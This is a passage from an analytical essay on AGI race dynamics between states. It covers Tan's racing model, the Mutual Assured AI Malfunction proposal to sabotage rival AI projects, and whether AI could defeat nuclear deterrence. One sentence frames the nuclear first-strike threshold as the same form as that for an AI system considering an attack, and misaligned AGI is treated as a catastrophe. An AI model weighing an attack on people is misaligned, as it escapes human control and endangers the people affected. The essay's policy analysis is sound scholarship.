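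D cancels because a state that waits suffers the same disaster. In the nuclear formula, only the attacker risks retaliation, so D counts against attacking. Tan's race has no such one-sided risk, because Tan assumes that the winner's AGI dominates the loser so completely that the loser cannot retaliate. The result depends heavily on that assumption. If the loser still had submarines, and trying to dominate it gave the winner an even chance of a loss of 100, the smallest prize worth racing for would rise from 2 to 52. More generally, adding a penalty to Tan's algebra that only the first state suffers makes deterrence work again.

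The assumption that the rival is sure to deploy if the state waits matters almost as much. If there were a one in ten chance that the rival would hold back permanently, the smallest prize worth racing for would rise from 2 to 12 with D at 100, and to 102 with D at 1,000. The size of the disaster therefore matters again once restraint might be mutual. An earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon is more hopeful largely for this reason. As Tan describes it, the two states choose whether to race before the race begins, and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI would exceed the benefit of being first.

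Wanting to avoid a disaster can make a state hurry. Suppose a state believes that its own AGI has a 50 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 49 percent. If the harm from a disaster, D, is 100, that one percentage point is worth 1 to the state, which covers the whole cost of deploying. It would go first even if there were no prize for winning. In this model, the more a government fears the disaster, the smaller the safety advantage it needs to justify hurrying.

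Tan proposes either penalizing the first state to deploy an unsafe system or sharing the gains. In the example, the state that came second would need about 49.5 percent of the gains to keep both sides from deploying too early. A penalty with the same effect would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which Tan concedes nobody could post as a deposit. Inspections would slow the race while both states were far from AGI, but could speed it up once one of them learned that the other was close.

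### Threats to sabotage AI projects

Rivals might instead stop a dangerous project before it finishes. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrence framework called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals' survival whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so the rivals will disable the project by secretly sabotaging training runs, by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. No state would make the attempt if it expected this response. The proposal is partly a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival and use force, as Delaney's restatement in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* makes clear. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend it on that basis in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that if states are likely to threaten sabotage anyway,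 it's better to make those threats part of a stable arrangement.

Sabotage deters less than nuclear retaliation if the state loses only the money it spent on the project. Suppose a decisive lead is worth 100 and the project costs 1. A state will try unless sabotage works more than 99 percent of the time. If a blocked attempt also led to a war that did the state 100 worth of damage, sabotage would only have to work about half the time. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore deters much more effectively if it carries a risk of war, but every false alarm then carries the same risk.

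False alarms are likely because states can't see each other's progress clearly. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. If each of two states had a 2 percent chance per year of mistaking an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance, the chance of at least one mistake in ten years would be 33 percent. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, so each side would watch the other with near paranoia, a point Mazarr repeats in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They also doubt the threat itself, since neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. And a state that reached superintelligence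 before the attack could prevent it.

Mazarr's deepest objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each disperse, harden and defend its own so that an attack would fail. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise favour a more resilient AI industry over winning the race or restricting it.

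*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, as Mazarr recommends, states that relied on MAIM could threaten only missile attacks, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Whether such protection is dangerous depends on what the protected AI can do. If it can't defeat a rival's deterrent, protecting it is like hiding a nuclear submarine, which reassures the owner without disarming anyone else. But protecting an AI that could defeat the deterrent would look more like preparing a first strike, and would make the rival more anxious.

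### What a decisive advantage would require

Both Tan's model and the case for MAIM rely on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines this as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that AI could provide such an advantage, because a state would have to meet many demanding technical conditions at once to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below disastrous levels.

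Rearranged, Tan's nuclear formula requires a chance of success above (I + D)/(V + D), the same form as the threshold for an AI system considering an attack. With a prize of 100 and a loss of 10,000 from retaliation, the attacker needs a 99 percent chance of disarming its rival completely. If the rival has four missile submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of finding each, it has only an 81 percent chance of finding all four. To reach 99 percent, it would need about a 99.75 percent chance of finding each one, and it would also have to destroy every silo, truck and bomber. Even a small retaliatory strike can be ruinous. In 1959 the British prime minister Harold Macmillan told President Eisenhower that eight bombs would be the end of the United Kingdom.

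The attacker could not rehearse the whole operation either. It would have one chance against a rival that was changing its defences, and it would rely on calculations that nobody had tested in a war. AI might make those calculations much better, and it might also improve missile defences enough to stop the few weapons that survived the attack. But the attacker would still have to build and deploy the sensors and interceptors, and the rival could use AI to hide its forces. Mazarr expects advances to come unevenly and to take years to turn into military advantage. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), the two researchers also think that deterrence will probably survive. They consider the question vital because a state that did escape retaliation would have unmatched power to threaten and coerce its rivals.

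For a state with a large and varied arsenal, then, AI seems more likely to make secure retaliation harder to maintain than to make it impossible. That makes Tan's assumption that the loser would be helpless doubtful for the United States and China, though much less so for a country with a few dozen missiles. A lead in AI would still matter. Nuclear retaliation deters only acts so serious that a government would risk destruction to answer them, and a state with far better AI could gain a great deal from trade, espionage and diplomacy without committing such an act.

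### The fear of losing deterrence

A state can also go to war because it wrongly believes that its deterrent is about to fail. In the nuclear formula, waiting is safe. Suppose instead that a state sees some chance that its rival will soon be able to subjugate it, which would be a loss of 100. Attacking first has a 90 percent chance of ending the threat and a 10 percent chance of leading to a war that is also a loss of 100, plus a loss of 1 either way. The expected loss from attacking is 11, so the state does better to attack if it puts the chance of subjugation above 11 percent, even though it gains only safety. If the attack had only a 10 percent chance of working, that threshold would be 91 percent.

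Subjugation can happen only if a decisive advantage is technically possible, the rival is on course to get it, and the rival wants to use it this way. Patell and Guest note that the United States' adversaries may doubt all three. If they give each condition a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the combined chance is 12.5 percent, just enough to justify the attack in this example. If reassurance lowered only the last probability, from 50 to 40 percent, the total would fall to 10 percent and they would not attack. Reassurance can therefore be useful without being completely convincing. Secure second-strike forces also help by lowering the first probability.

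Governments may also misjudge who is racing. The Chinese military researchers cited by Patell and Guest treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. An American firm could therefore alarm the Chinese government with a model that the US government had no plan to use as a weapon.

A state that promises restraint may break its promise once it becomes much stronger, a problem that also weakens bargains between humans and AI. Patell and Guest add that the state's leaders may change, or may want different things once they could achieve dominance. They propose "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it hard or impossible for the United States to threaten another country's survival. The strongest of these guarantees depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

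So far, the fear of falling decisively behind seems limited. Mazarr reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, while most accounts suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest and don't expect to be at a profound disadvantage soon. The fear could grow quickly if either government came to believe that its rival could leave it helpless by crossing a single threshold.

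The closest precedent for one state holding a decisive strategic advantage is the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Brodie observed at the time that the United States was relying on its reputation for benign intentions and its obvious weariness of war to calm other powers. The United States did not use the monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union did not start a war to end it. But the monopoly was far from a decisive advantage, because the Americans had few bombs at first and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe. The Soviet government was not reassured enough to stop racing, and it tested its own bomb in August 1949.
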